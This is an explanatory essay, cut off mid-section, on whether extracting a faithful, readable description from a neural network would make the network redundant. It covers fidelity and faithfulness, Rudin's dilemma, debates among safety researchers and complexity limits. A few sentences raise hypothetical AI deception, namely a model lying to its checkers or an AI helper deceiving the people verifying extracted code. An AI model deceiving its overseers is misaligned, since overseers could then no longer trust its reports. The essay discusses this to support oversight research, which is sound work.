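# Does successful interpretability make the neural network itself unnecessary?

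## What it means to extract knowledge from a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets during training. People use networks to translate languages, examine X-rays, score loan applications and write software, but developers usually cannot say how a network arrives at its output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its oldest aims is extraction, which means deriving from a trained network a description that a person can read, such as a set of rules, a formula or a program. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the idea to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant wrote a routine that drew logical rules out of a simple network.

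### How training sets the weights

A network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A network for loan applications might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history at the first layer and produce a single number at the last, which the lender treats as "approve" or "decline".

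Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the desired answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Developers design only the training process and do not write these detectors themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

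Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers also contain attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other words it can access. One head might link a pronoun to the name it stands for.

Neural networks are hard to understand even when their weights are public. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model online, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone with enough storage can look up any of them, but will learn almost nothing about how the model will respond to a request. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write out a whole language model as a single giant formula,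 complete and correct, and still have no useful explanation of its behaviour in a particular case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the gap using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical or numerical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, but they lack the algorithm and often a precise account of the goal.

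A neural network is hard to understand partly because of its size, and partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label each neuron and follow the connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own overlapping combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something such as a topic or a grammatical role. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Features and circuits don't come labelled, so researchers have to work out what each one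 represents or does. The network's algorithm may also be one that no person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, a method researchers identified only after the network had learned it.

### Outputs, inner workings and the truth

Researchers can compare rules extracted from a network with the network's outputs, its internal computation, or the facts it is supposed to get right. A good match with one does not guarantee a good match with the others.

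Fidelity concerns outputs. It is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy concerns the world, and is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer, whatever the network's answer may be. Write N(x) for the network's output on an input x, R(x) for the output of the rules, and h(x) for the correct answer. Zhou's definitions, with x drawn from a set of test cases, are then:

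fidelity = 1 − Prob[ R(x) ≠ N(x) ]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[ R(x) ≠ h(x) ]

Suppose that a lender has a network for loan applications and that an analyst has extracted this rule from it:

- Approve if income is at least €30,000 and the applicant has missed no more than one payment.
- Otherwise decline.

The table sets the rule beside the network for ten invented applicants. The correct answer is "approve" for an applicant who would repay and "decline" for one who would not. (A real lender never finds out what a declined applicant would have done. Here the example simply stipulates it.)

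| Applicant | Income (€ thousand) | Missed payments | Network | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | 38 | 0 | approve | approve | decline |
| 4 | 33 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| 5 | 61 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 6 | 48 | 3 | decline | decline | approve |
| 7 | 27 | 0 | decline | decline | decline |
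| 8 | 22 | 2 | decline | decline | decline |
| 9 | 31 | 1 | decline | approve | approve |
| 10 | 19 | 4 | decline | decline | decline |

The rule and the network differ only on applicant 9, so the rule's fidelity is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The rule is wrong about applicants 3 and 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The network is wrong about those two and also about applicant 9, where the rule is right, so the network's accuracy is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

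Small changes to the rule can raise accuracy while lowering fidelity, or the reverse. If the analyst deletes the condition about missed payments, applicant 6 gets a loan. The rule now differs from the network on two applicants and is wrong about only one, so fidelity drops to 0.8 while accuracy rises to 0.9. If the analyst keeps both conditions and raises the income threshold to €32,000, the rule matches the network on all ten applicants, so fidelity is 1 and accuracy must fall to 0.7, the same as the network's. Zhou presented this conflict as a general dilemma for the field.

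*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more exact definition, in which an explanation is an algorithm with intermediate steps. It is faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations layer by layer.

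The version of the loan rule with a fidelity of 1 can still fail this test. Suppose the network uses income and home district but not missed payments, and applicant 6, the only one with a high income and several missed payments, lives in a district that lowers the score. The rule then gives the right output for applicant 6 but for the wrong reason. The analyst could not detect this from the ten cases, but an eleventh applicant from the same district, with an income of €50,000 and no missed payments, would get "approve" from the rule and "decline" from the network.

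An explanation can also convince people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a convincing explanation plausible, and they illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model. They also note that some researchers use "fidelity", "transparency" or "accountability" for what others call faithfulness.

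Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for some tasks or some regions of input. Their reason is that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means there will always be some input on which the two differ. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree that depends on the data used to test it. An explanation that holds up on ordinary applicants may fail once researchers alter values inside the network to see what changes.

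Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the description. In rule extraction the usual measure is a count of the rules and of the conditions in each rule. By that measure the loan rule with one condition beats the rule with two. The count is crude, because a single condition about an obscure financial index is short and still means nothing to most loan officers. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the difficulty of an explanation depends on who is reading, and they relate it to faithfulness through description length:

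length of the behaviour = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are whatever must be added to the explanation to recover the network's behaviour. For the ten applicants, the original loan rule needs only one, "decline applicant 9". For a large network, the list of corrections could be far longer than the explanation. The list is one way to measure the unexplained remainder, the part of the computation that the explanation does not capture. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They also want the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, because the loan rule would qualify if only the final outputs had to match.

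### Routes to a description

Querying a network from outside is the least demanding way to extract its knowledge. The analyst feeds in inputs, records the outputs and fits rules to the pairs. Specialists in rule extraction call such methods pedagogical. These methods need no access to the weights, so an outsider can use them on a company's private system. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, which is why Millière and Buckner hold that research on what language models can do has to look inside them. Well-chosen queries can rule out some of the possible mechanisms. Submitting two loan applications that differ only in home district would expose the hidden dependence on district, but the analyst would have to think of testing for it.

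Other methods, called decompositional, work directly from the weights. They find which combinations of inputs activate each neuron, write these as rules, and assemble the rules into a description of the whole network. Some algorithms combine this approach with querying. Decompositional methods suit small networks whose neurons have definite meanings. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its rule will be correct but tell the reader very little.

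A third possibility is to train a readable copy. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make cheaper language models, but those students are also neural networks and are no easier to read than their teachers. For extraction, the student has to be a model people can follow directly, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules. Such a student is called a surrogate, and the natural way to score it is by fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the network's. Because a surrogate also makes predictions, a lender could run it in place of the network. The lender could also use an interpretable model from the start, as Cynthia Rudin argues people should, at least where the stakes are high.

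Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the internal parts of a neural network. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: divide the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is itself a research problem, because neurons, attention heads and layers don't work well as the components. For the last step, researchers can use a replacement test, in which they swap a part of the network for its explanation and measure how much the network's behaviour changes.

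Researchers can also start from a concept and search for it inside the network. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. A probe on the loan network might recover the number of missed payments with high accuracy even though the network does not use that number in its decision. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. A probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

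### What an overseer has to know

Oversight means checking, correcting or withdrawing an AI system on the basis of evidence about what it does and why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the overseer needs four things: the power to change the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The knowledge covers what the system is doing, what risks it poses, how the overseer can intervene and what each intervention would do. According to the paper, the overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

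The EU's AI Act sets a similar standard. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not require an account of every weight. Credit decisions fall under these rules, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duties start to apply to such systems.

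An overseer of the loan network who had only the rule that matches it perfectly on ten applicants would miss the most important fact about it, which is that the home district affects the decision. An overseer who knew only that fact about the weights could order a check of past refusals or take the network out of service. The second overseer's knowledge is far more useful, even though it describes much less of the network. But finding it required knowing where to look, and the network could still hold other surprises.

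If a description captured everything a network computes, would anyone still need the network? If it left something out, could it still help people oversee the network while it stays in use?

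## The argument that an explanation is either redundant or unreliable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, answers no to both questions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes about decisions on bail, parole, credit and medical treatment, and about the surrogates that people use to explain black boxes. A black box here means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. The argument goes like this:

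1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that reproduces its behaviour.
2. If the second model is completely faithful to what the black box computes, it equals the black box.
3. In that case people can use the second model and do not need the black box.
4. If the second model is not completely faithful, it is wrong about the black box for some inputs.
5. People who cannot tell where it is wrong cannot trust it.
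6. People who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either.

So an explanation either replaces the black box or gives no reason to trust it. Rudin gives the example of a second model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and a defendant or patient cannot know whether theirs is. Rudin does not expect a perfect copy, because a black box with a perfect readable copy would have been interpretable all along, so anything still called an explanation must be wrong somewhere.

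Two of the steps need qualifying. First, the copy has to be readable as well as complete, since otherwise a printout of all the weights would count as a replacement. Second, the last step is too strong, because a lender who has tested a network on thousands of past loans has some reason to rely on it even if the explanation is poor. The step is strongest against an institution that offers the explanation as its main reason for trust. How much a given rate of agreement guarantees about a new case is a mathematical question whose answer depends on where the disagreements fall.

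### An imitation that uses the wrong variable

Rudin also objects that an imitation can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, as the loan rule did for applicant 6. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It predicts whether a person will be arrested after release, and its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

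A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a tool gives a risk score of 8 to anyone under 25 and a score of 2 to everyone else. An investigator who does not know this has the scores of four people and fits a linear formula to them:

score = 11 − 0.3 × age + 3 (if the person belongs to group A)

| Person | Age | Group | Tool's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | A | 8 | 8 |
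| 2 | 40 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | B | 2 | 2 |

The formula matches the tool on all four people, so its fidelity is 1. But it adds three points for belonging to group A, while the tool ignores group membership. A straight line cannot follow the sudden drop at 25, and for these four people the extra points happen to make up the difference. The mistake shows up only when the formula is used on someone new, such as a 20-year-old from group B, for whom the formula gives 5 and the tool gives 8.

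Rudin proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. A summary can still matter to a court. It might show that a tool gives higher scores to one racial group, which can be true whether or not the tool's formula includes race. But a court that mistook the summary for an explanation might order the company to delete race from the formula, which would change nothing if race was never in it.

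The same paper points out that the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges have to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. A judge who learns this one fact still knows very little about the formula, but can correct for the omission. Rudin concludes that a transparent model would have let the judge see the omission directly. But the example also shows a gap in the argument, because an explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. Rudin's premises concern explanations that imitate the whole model, such as a surrogate that agrees with it in 90% of cases and is wrong about an unknown tenth.

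### Building an understandable system instead

Rudin disputes the common belief that using a readable model from the start reduces accuracy. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used cable records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team far more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful variables. Rudin also points to a list of three rules that predicts arrests as well as COMPAS does.

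Most of this evidence concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible in image recognition too, without loss of accuracy. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers disagree and see a significant advantage for deep networks in image recognition and translation. Nobody had built a readable alternative to language models when Rudin wrote.

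*Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) argues that researchers should consider building AI systems from parts they understand, such as separate modules, probability models and formal proofs. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compares two ways of getting a safe vehicle: repairing a broken car, or studying a healthy elephant until its behaviour is safe and predictable. The car is a system built from understood parts, and the elephant is a trained network. Krueger reasons that if mechanistic interpretability can fully succeed, simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour, and engineers could build with those principles directly. If there are no such principles, interpretability will not deliver safe systems either. Rudin holds that a finished explanation would replace the network, whereas Krueger treats the mere possibility of such an explanation as a reason to doubt that researchers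 should start from a network at all. Krueger calls the argument "handwavy" and says only that building from the ground up may be better.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that there is no car to repair. Engineers have something more like the car in the Flintstones cartoons, which looks like a car only until someone sees the passengers' legs running underneath. On this view, people study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry needed to build an engine. Krueger answered that this would make interpretability harder as well, since researchers would have to use its tools to discover principles that nobody yet knows. Krueger also said that most people in the field state a more modest aim: to find out whether a model is deceptive and, if so, withhold it or train it differently.

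Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, accepted part of the argument. Nanda found Krueger's conclusion somewhat plausible if "interpretable" means that people understand a system well enough to build it from scratch, but thought they were unlikely ever to understand one that well. Nanda would count interpretability as successful if researchers could trace any behaviour to a combination of understandable pieces. Even then, people might be unable to work out for themselves which pieces to make and how to connect them, and training a large network might remain the easier way to get them. Krueger replied that researchers can work towards any level of understanding either by extracting pieces from a network or by assembling them, and that nobody has shown extraction to be easier. Recognising a good circuit may well be easier than designing one, but researchers still have to find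 the circuits in a trained network.

The evidence in 2022 favoured Krueger. LawrenceC, a commenter who defended interpretability, conceded that the field had not yet recovered from a large network any algorithm that people could not have written more easily themselves. In a short follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), Krueger described the choice as one between engineering and reverse engineering. Trained networks are more capable than hand-built systems but less well understood. Competition encourages developers to start from trained networks, although starting from hand-built systems is better for safety. Krueger recommended pursuing both approaches.

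### A language model in Python

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, treats the first horn of Rudin's dilemma, that an explanation could make the network redundant, as a goal. In a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Bushnaq said that researchers will know they have a language model's algorithms when they can write a language model themselves in Python, without any training, and it does a decent job. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had described much the same standard, imagining an intermediate language in which programmers could directly write a strong image recogniser or Go player. By this standard, researchers would prove that they understood a network by writing a program that could replace it.

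Bushnaq thinks this is possible because networks work on data they have never seen. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to the same text, would memorise the text and fail on the first new sentence. GPT-3 can handle new sentences, so Bushnaq infers that training found something much simpler than the raw list of weights. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why networks generalise, provides some of the support for this inference. Many different settings of the weights produce the same function, so the number of weights overstates how complex the function is. If the best settings form a line rather than a single point, the network behaves as though it had one parameter fewer, and if they form a plane, as though it had two fewer.

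Segerie called this one of the best arguments for interpretability, but saw two problems with it. Humans may be unable to understand even a short description. And even if they could, writing the program from scratch would be easier than recovering it from a network. Segerie compared this to finding a bug in a module that is hard to follow. The programmer can patch code they only half understand, or work out what the module should do and rewrite it. Segerie would rewrite it, using language models to help draft and improve the code.

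Bushnaq answered that people had tried for a long time to write language programs by hand, without much success, and that coding assistants could write only what a human programmer could also write. An AI able to invent the missing algorithms might be clever enough to deceive the people checking it. Segerie pointed out that an AI that helped with the reverse engineering would pose the same danger. The remark about coding assistants described the tools of 2023, and today's are far more capable. This strengthens Segerie's side on how much work rewriting would take, but leaves open how people would check the result.

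Lillicrap and Kording give reasons to doubt that the description would ever be short. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go, and however many rules a player has learned, learning the rest would still improve their play a good deal. Networks that recognise everyday images did not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. One reader of the debate similarly argued that reducing a language model from a trillion parameters to an effective hundred million would still leave far too much for a person to take in. Bushnaq's argument supports the existence of a description shorter than the weights but leaves open whether anyone could read it.

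### What people might still need the network for

Suppose that researchers did write the Python program. Whether they could then throw the network away depends on what they were using it for.

Rudin's conclusion holds for making predictions. A program that gives the right output for every input can do the network's job, even if it computes that output differently. It does have to run, because a description of which circuits matter would not tell a lender whom to approve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be detailed enough that a programmer could turn them into working code. An explanation of the whole network that met this standard would also meet Rudin's condition for dropping the network. The replacement need not be a perfect copy, since the original loan rule disagreed with the network about applicant 9 and was the more accurate of the two.

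The network may still be needed to discover the program. Bushnaq observes that in 2005 engineers already knew how to store facts in a database, but could not write a program that could hold a conversation. Training found the algorithms they lacked. Rudin also accepts black boxes at this stage, for instance to establish how accurate a model can be before looking for a readable one that does as well. Krueger's objection would hold if inventing the algorithms turned out to take less work than extracting them. Even if extraction takes less work, the network becomes unnecessary only once the extraction is finished. A company that trains a new model every few months would need to repeat it each time, because the new network may contain algorithms that the old program lacks.

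A network also stores knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which people know are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns and children, and appear in red in a famous song. These facts can't be derived from a general principle, so a system has to store each one. Bushnaq does not see this as a serious obstacle, because the part of a language model that holds the name of Tom Cruise's mother works like a hard disk and is relatively easy to understand. In Bushnaq's view, the difficult part is how the model determines when to look something up. If the facts can be separated from the algorithm in this way, engineers could replace the weights with a short program and an enormous but ordinary database.

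The facts and the algorithm may not separate neatly. Segerie notes that strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and that what looks like a general strategy in a chess program could be a large collection of memorised positions. Even if the two did separate neatly, an overseer would still need to check the facts, because someone can understand perfectly how a database retrieves its entries and still not know that one of them is false.

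Finally, the network may be the thing that people need to oversee. If a lender keeps using the network, an explanation helps only if it is true of that network. If the lender switches to the program, somebody has to oversee the program instead. Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) explains why that could be harder than it looks. Its example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because of its labels, but the mathematics does not depend on them, and the same diagram could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to work out what each variable stands for, which is the same problem that researchers face with a neuron.

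The loan rule avoids this problem because its inputs have meanings that were defined in advance. "Income" is the number that the applicant entered under that heading. In a program extracted from a language model, the variables would be quantities that arose in training and that a researcher later named. If a researcher labels one of them "user is lying" and the label is slightly wrong, every line of code that mentions it will mislead the reader. In the exchange with Krueger, Wentworth argued that trustworthy symbols therefore require interpretability. Krueger thought that a better theory of training, together with experiments, might justify the same confidence.

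One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that size matters too. If a hand-built model has 5 unlabelled parameters and the network has 5,000, the hand-built model is obviously easier to understand, but if they have a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is understandable in practice. This is a good objection, and it means that the benefit of replacing a network depends on how small the replacement is. Krueger reached a similar view in the follow-up, after a reader remarked that large programs contain unforeseen bugs even when programmers have labelled everything properly. Krueger replied that the main obstacle with a very complex system is people's limited ability to comprehend any full explanation of it, and saw no reason to think that reverse engineering would overcome this more easily than engineering.

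Besides checking what each part of a network means, an overseer has to check how it is used. Segerie imagines a program with notes on every function, including one that responds to the sight of a gun. The program could use that function for defence or attack, so an overseer would have to know what it does in combination with everything else, and often what the surrounding system does with the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that mechanistic interpretability explains a model, but people usually deal with a larger system in which the model may call other software or work with other models. An explanation of the model alone can miss how that system behaves.

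### Partial explanations of a network that stays in use

An overseer who has no replacement for the network has to work with partial explanations. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, defended them in reply to Krueger, arguing that researchers can get some evidence about whether a language model is lying without understanding how it chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word. Krueger called this almost trivially true and said that the disagreement was about how much evidence they would get. Krueger thought that researchers probably do need to understand that choice before they can determine that a model is lying.

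LawrenceC suggested that incomplete understanding could also be used to put bounds on what an AI will do. Scott Emmons asked how that could work, since the part that nobody understands might break the guarantee. This is Rudin's objection again, and it is a strong one against guarantees. It is weaker against Greenblatt's proposal, because a lie detector that catches only some lies is still useful, provided that nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of honesty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the right level of detail in an explanation depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model.

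Philosophers of science have a more general reply to Rudin, which is that false explanations are normal. Fleisher restates Rudin's objection in three premises. The explanation computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes gives different outputs, and an explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and agrees with Rudin that a perfect readable copy would make the black box unnecessary, but rejects the inference from inaccuracy to a lack of understanding.

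The ideal gas law shows why:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, but it gives roughly correct answers over a wide range of conditions, and people who learn it understand gases better. Biologists go further from the truth when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and these false assumptions let biologists see how sharing food pays off in the long run. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

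Fleisher argues that LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, idealises in the same way. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME runs the network on many slightly altered versions of the application. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original, and reports which factors counted most. The network does not compute a linear formula, but the report can still be informative. For example, LIME showed that a classifier separating wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. An overseer who learned this would know that the classifier was likely to fail on other pictures, without knowing much else about it.

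Lillicrap and Kording, writing about brains, had raised a problem with the comparison to gases. A few quantities can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be different and carry the effects of a lifetime of learning. The same worry applies to a trained network, in which each weight reflects the training data in its own way. The bats are a better comparison for Fleisher's purposes, since real bats differ from one another and the model is still useful.

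### When an idealisation misleads

Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, and asks how to tell a useful idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a bad one is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but allowed nitrogen from farms to travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit. The limit distorted something that made a large difference to the question people were asking, whereas the gas law ignores something that makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature.

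Sullivan concludes from this that an explanation of a black box should distort only what makes no difference to the decision. One way to test an explanation is to remove the factors it treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still gives the same answer. The loan rule that matched the network on all ten applicants would fail this test, because it leaves out the home district, and changing applicant 6's recorded district would change the network's answer.

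The popular methods do badly by these standards. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method matched the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. In another, researchers built classifiers for which LIME and a similar method called SHAP failed to show the factor that mattered most. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly applied the test of removing irrelevant factors. Fleisher concedes that current methods often identify different factors as important, and says the analogy with science shows only that such methods could succeed.

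An explanation can also mislead when people mistake its purpose. Some methods tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as paying off a debt. That may be good advice, but if the applicant's gender counted most, it hides the main reason for the decision. An applicant who mistakes the advice for that reason will not know that there is anything to contest. Sullivan thinks advice should leave out the main reason only if the user knows that it is advice.

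Andrés Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, doubts that simple surrogates fit Sullivan's rule at all. A surrogate is usually one of many that imitate the network about equally well using different factors, so its success at imitation doesn't show that it has isolated the factors that made the difference. Scientists also won't gradually correct it, as they do some simplified theories, because a fully corrected surrogate would be the model it was supposed to explain. Páez thus accepts Rudin's point about perfect copies and values surrogates for what people can do with them. In his view, a surrogate should approximate the original reasonably well, and tests should show that users can reason with it. In one study, people using a decision tree that imitated a diabetes model answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people using a list of rules.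 Such tests are uncommon. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers on one type of explanation in which only 36 included any study with users.

Rudin's side can answer that these tests measure whether people understand the tree. The tree is a reliable guide to the diabetes model only where their predictions match, and the people for whom the predictions differ do not know it. Users of the gas law are better off because they know that it breaks down at high pressure and have a more accurate equation to use then.

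Software also differs from gases in that a court or a bank can often replace its model with a simpler one, whereas physicists idealise a gas because they cannot replace it. Some of Páez's own examples support this, including a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist uses only a defendant's age and whether they had previously failed to appear in court, yet on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did as well as a black box that used 64 factors. A court with that checklist has little reason to keep the black box and use the checklist to explain it.

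This answer works where a readable model performs as well as a black box, and Rudin had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. Where no readable model performs nearly as well, as with general-purpose language models, an overseer can still use Rudin's argument to refuse the model for a particular decision. If the model stays in use, the overseer is better off knowing about the snow in the background, as long as nobody takes that one finding as evidence that the rest of the model is sound.

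## Mathematical limits on exact and partial descriptions

For many neural networks, a computer can produce a description that is complete and exact but useless. The simplest cases are networks built with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron in such a network is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to the weighted sum of its inputs. Once an analyst knows which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, so a decision tree can describe the network by covering each combination of on and off neurons.

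### A network rewritten as a tree

Take an invented network that scores loan applicants on their income x and their debts y, both in tens of thousands of euros. It has two hidden neurons, which are neurons between the inputs and the output:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − 2)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1

The lender approves anyone whose score is above zero. The neuron h₁ is on when income exceeds debts, and h₂ is on when debts exceed €20,000, so there are four cases.

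| Income above debts? | Debts above €20,000? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | decline |
| no | yes | 3 − 2y, which is below −1 | decline |
| yes | no | x − y − 1 | approve if x > y + 1 |
| yes | yes | x − 3y + 3 | approve if x > 3y − 3 |

The two cases in the upper half of the table merge, since both end in a refusal. The lender declines anyone whose debts are at least as large as their income. Other applicants with debts of up to €20,000 need an income more than €10,000 above their debts. Above €20,000 of debt, each extra €10,000 of debt requires another €30,000 of income. An applicant with an income of €50,000 and debts of €30,000 gets a score of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 from the network. The tree requires an income of more than €60,000 for that debt, so it declines the applicant too. The tree and the network agree on every possible input, and here the tree is easier to read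 than the weights.

The same procedure works on a much larger scale. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has an exactly equivalent decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for the conversion. The difficulty is finding and storing all the branches.

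With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the plane of possible applicants with a line, and ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces. Later layers cut the pieces again and can repeat the same pattern of cuts in many of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) quotes a formula for how many pieces a network of a given shape can reach. For two inputs and five layers of ten neurons, it gives more than 21 million. Adding a sixth layer multiplies that figure by 25, and widening all five layers to 20 neurons multiplies it by almost a thousand. The number of pieces cannot exceed 2 to the power of the number of neurons, but for 50 neurons that limit is about a quadrillion.

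Some of these pieces may merge, as two did in the example, but this is not guaranteed. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2 to the power of M end points, so 20 neurons can represent a tree with about a million. This is possible because many branches share the same weights. In such cases the network is the shorter description. A lender could delete the network and run the tree instead, but it would understand its own decisions no better than before.

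### Searching for a short description

An overseer therefore needs a description that is short as well as correct, and finding one can be very hard. Zhou reports a 1996 result by M. Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, as is learning rules directly from the data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known hard problems in scheduling, routing and logic. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

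Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, prove similar results for circuits. It is NP-hard to decide if a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, whether the outputs must match on one particular input or on every possible input.

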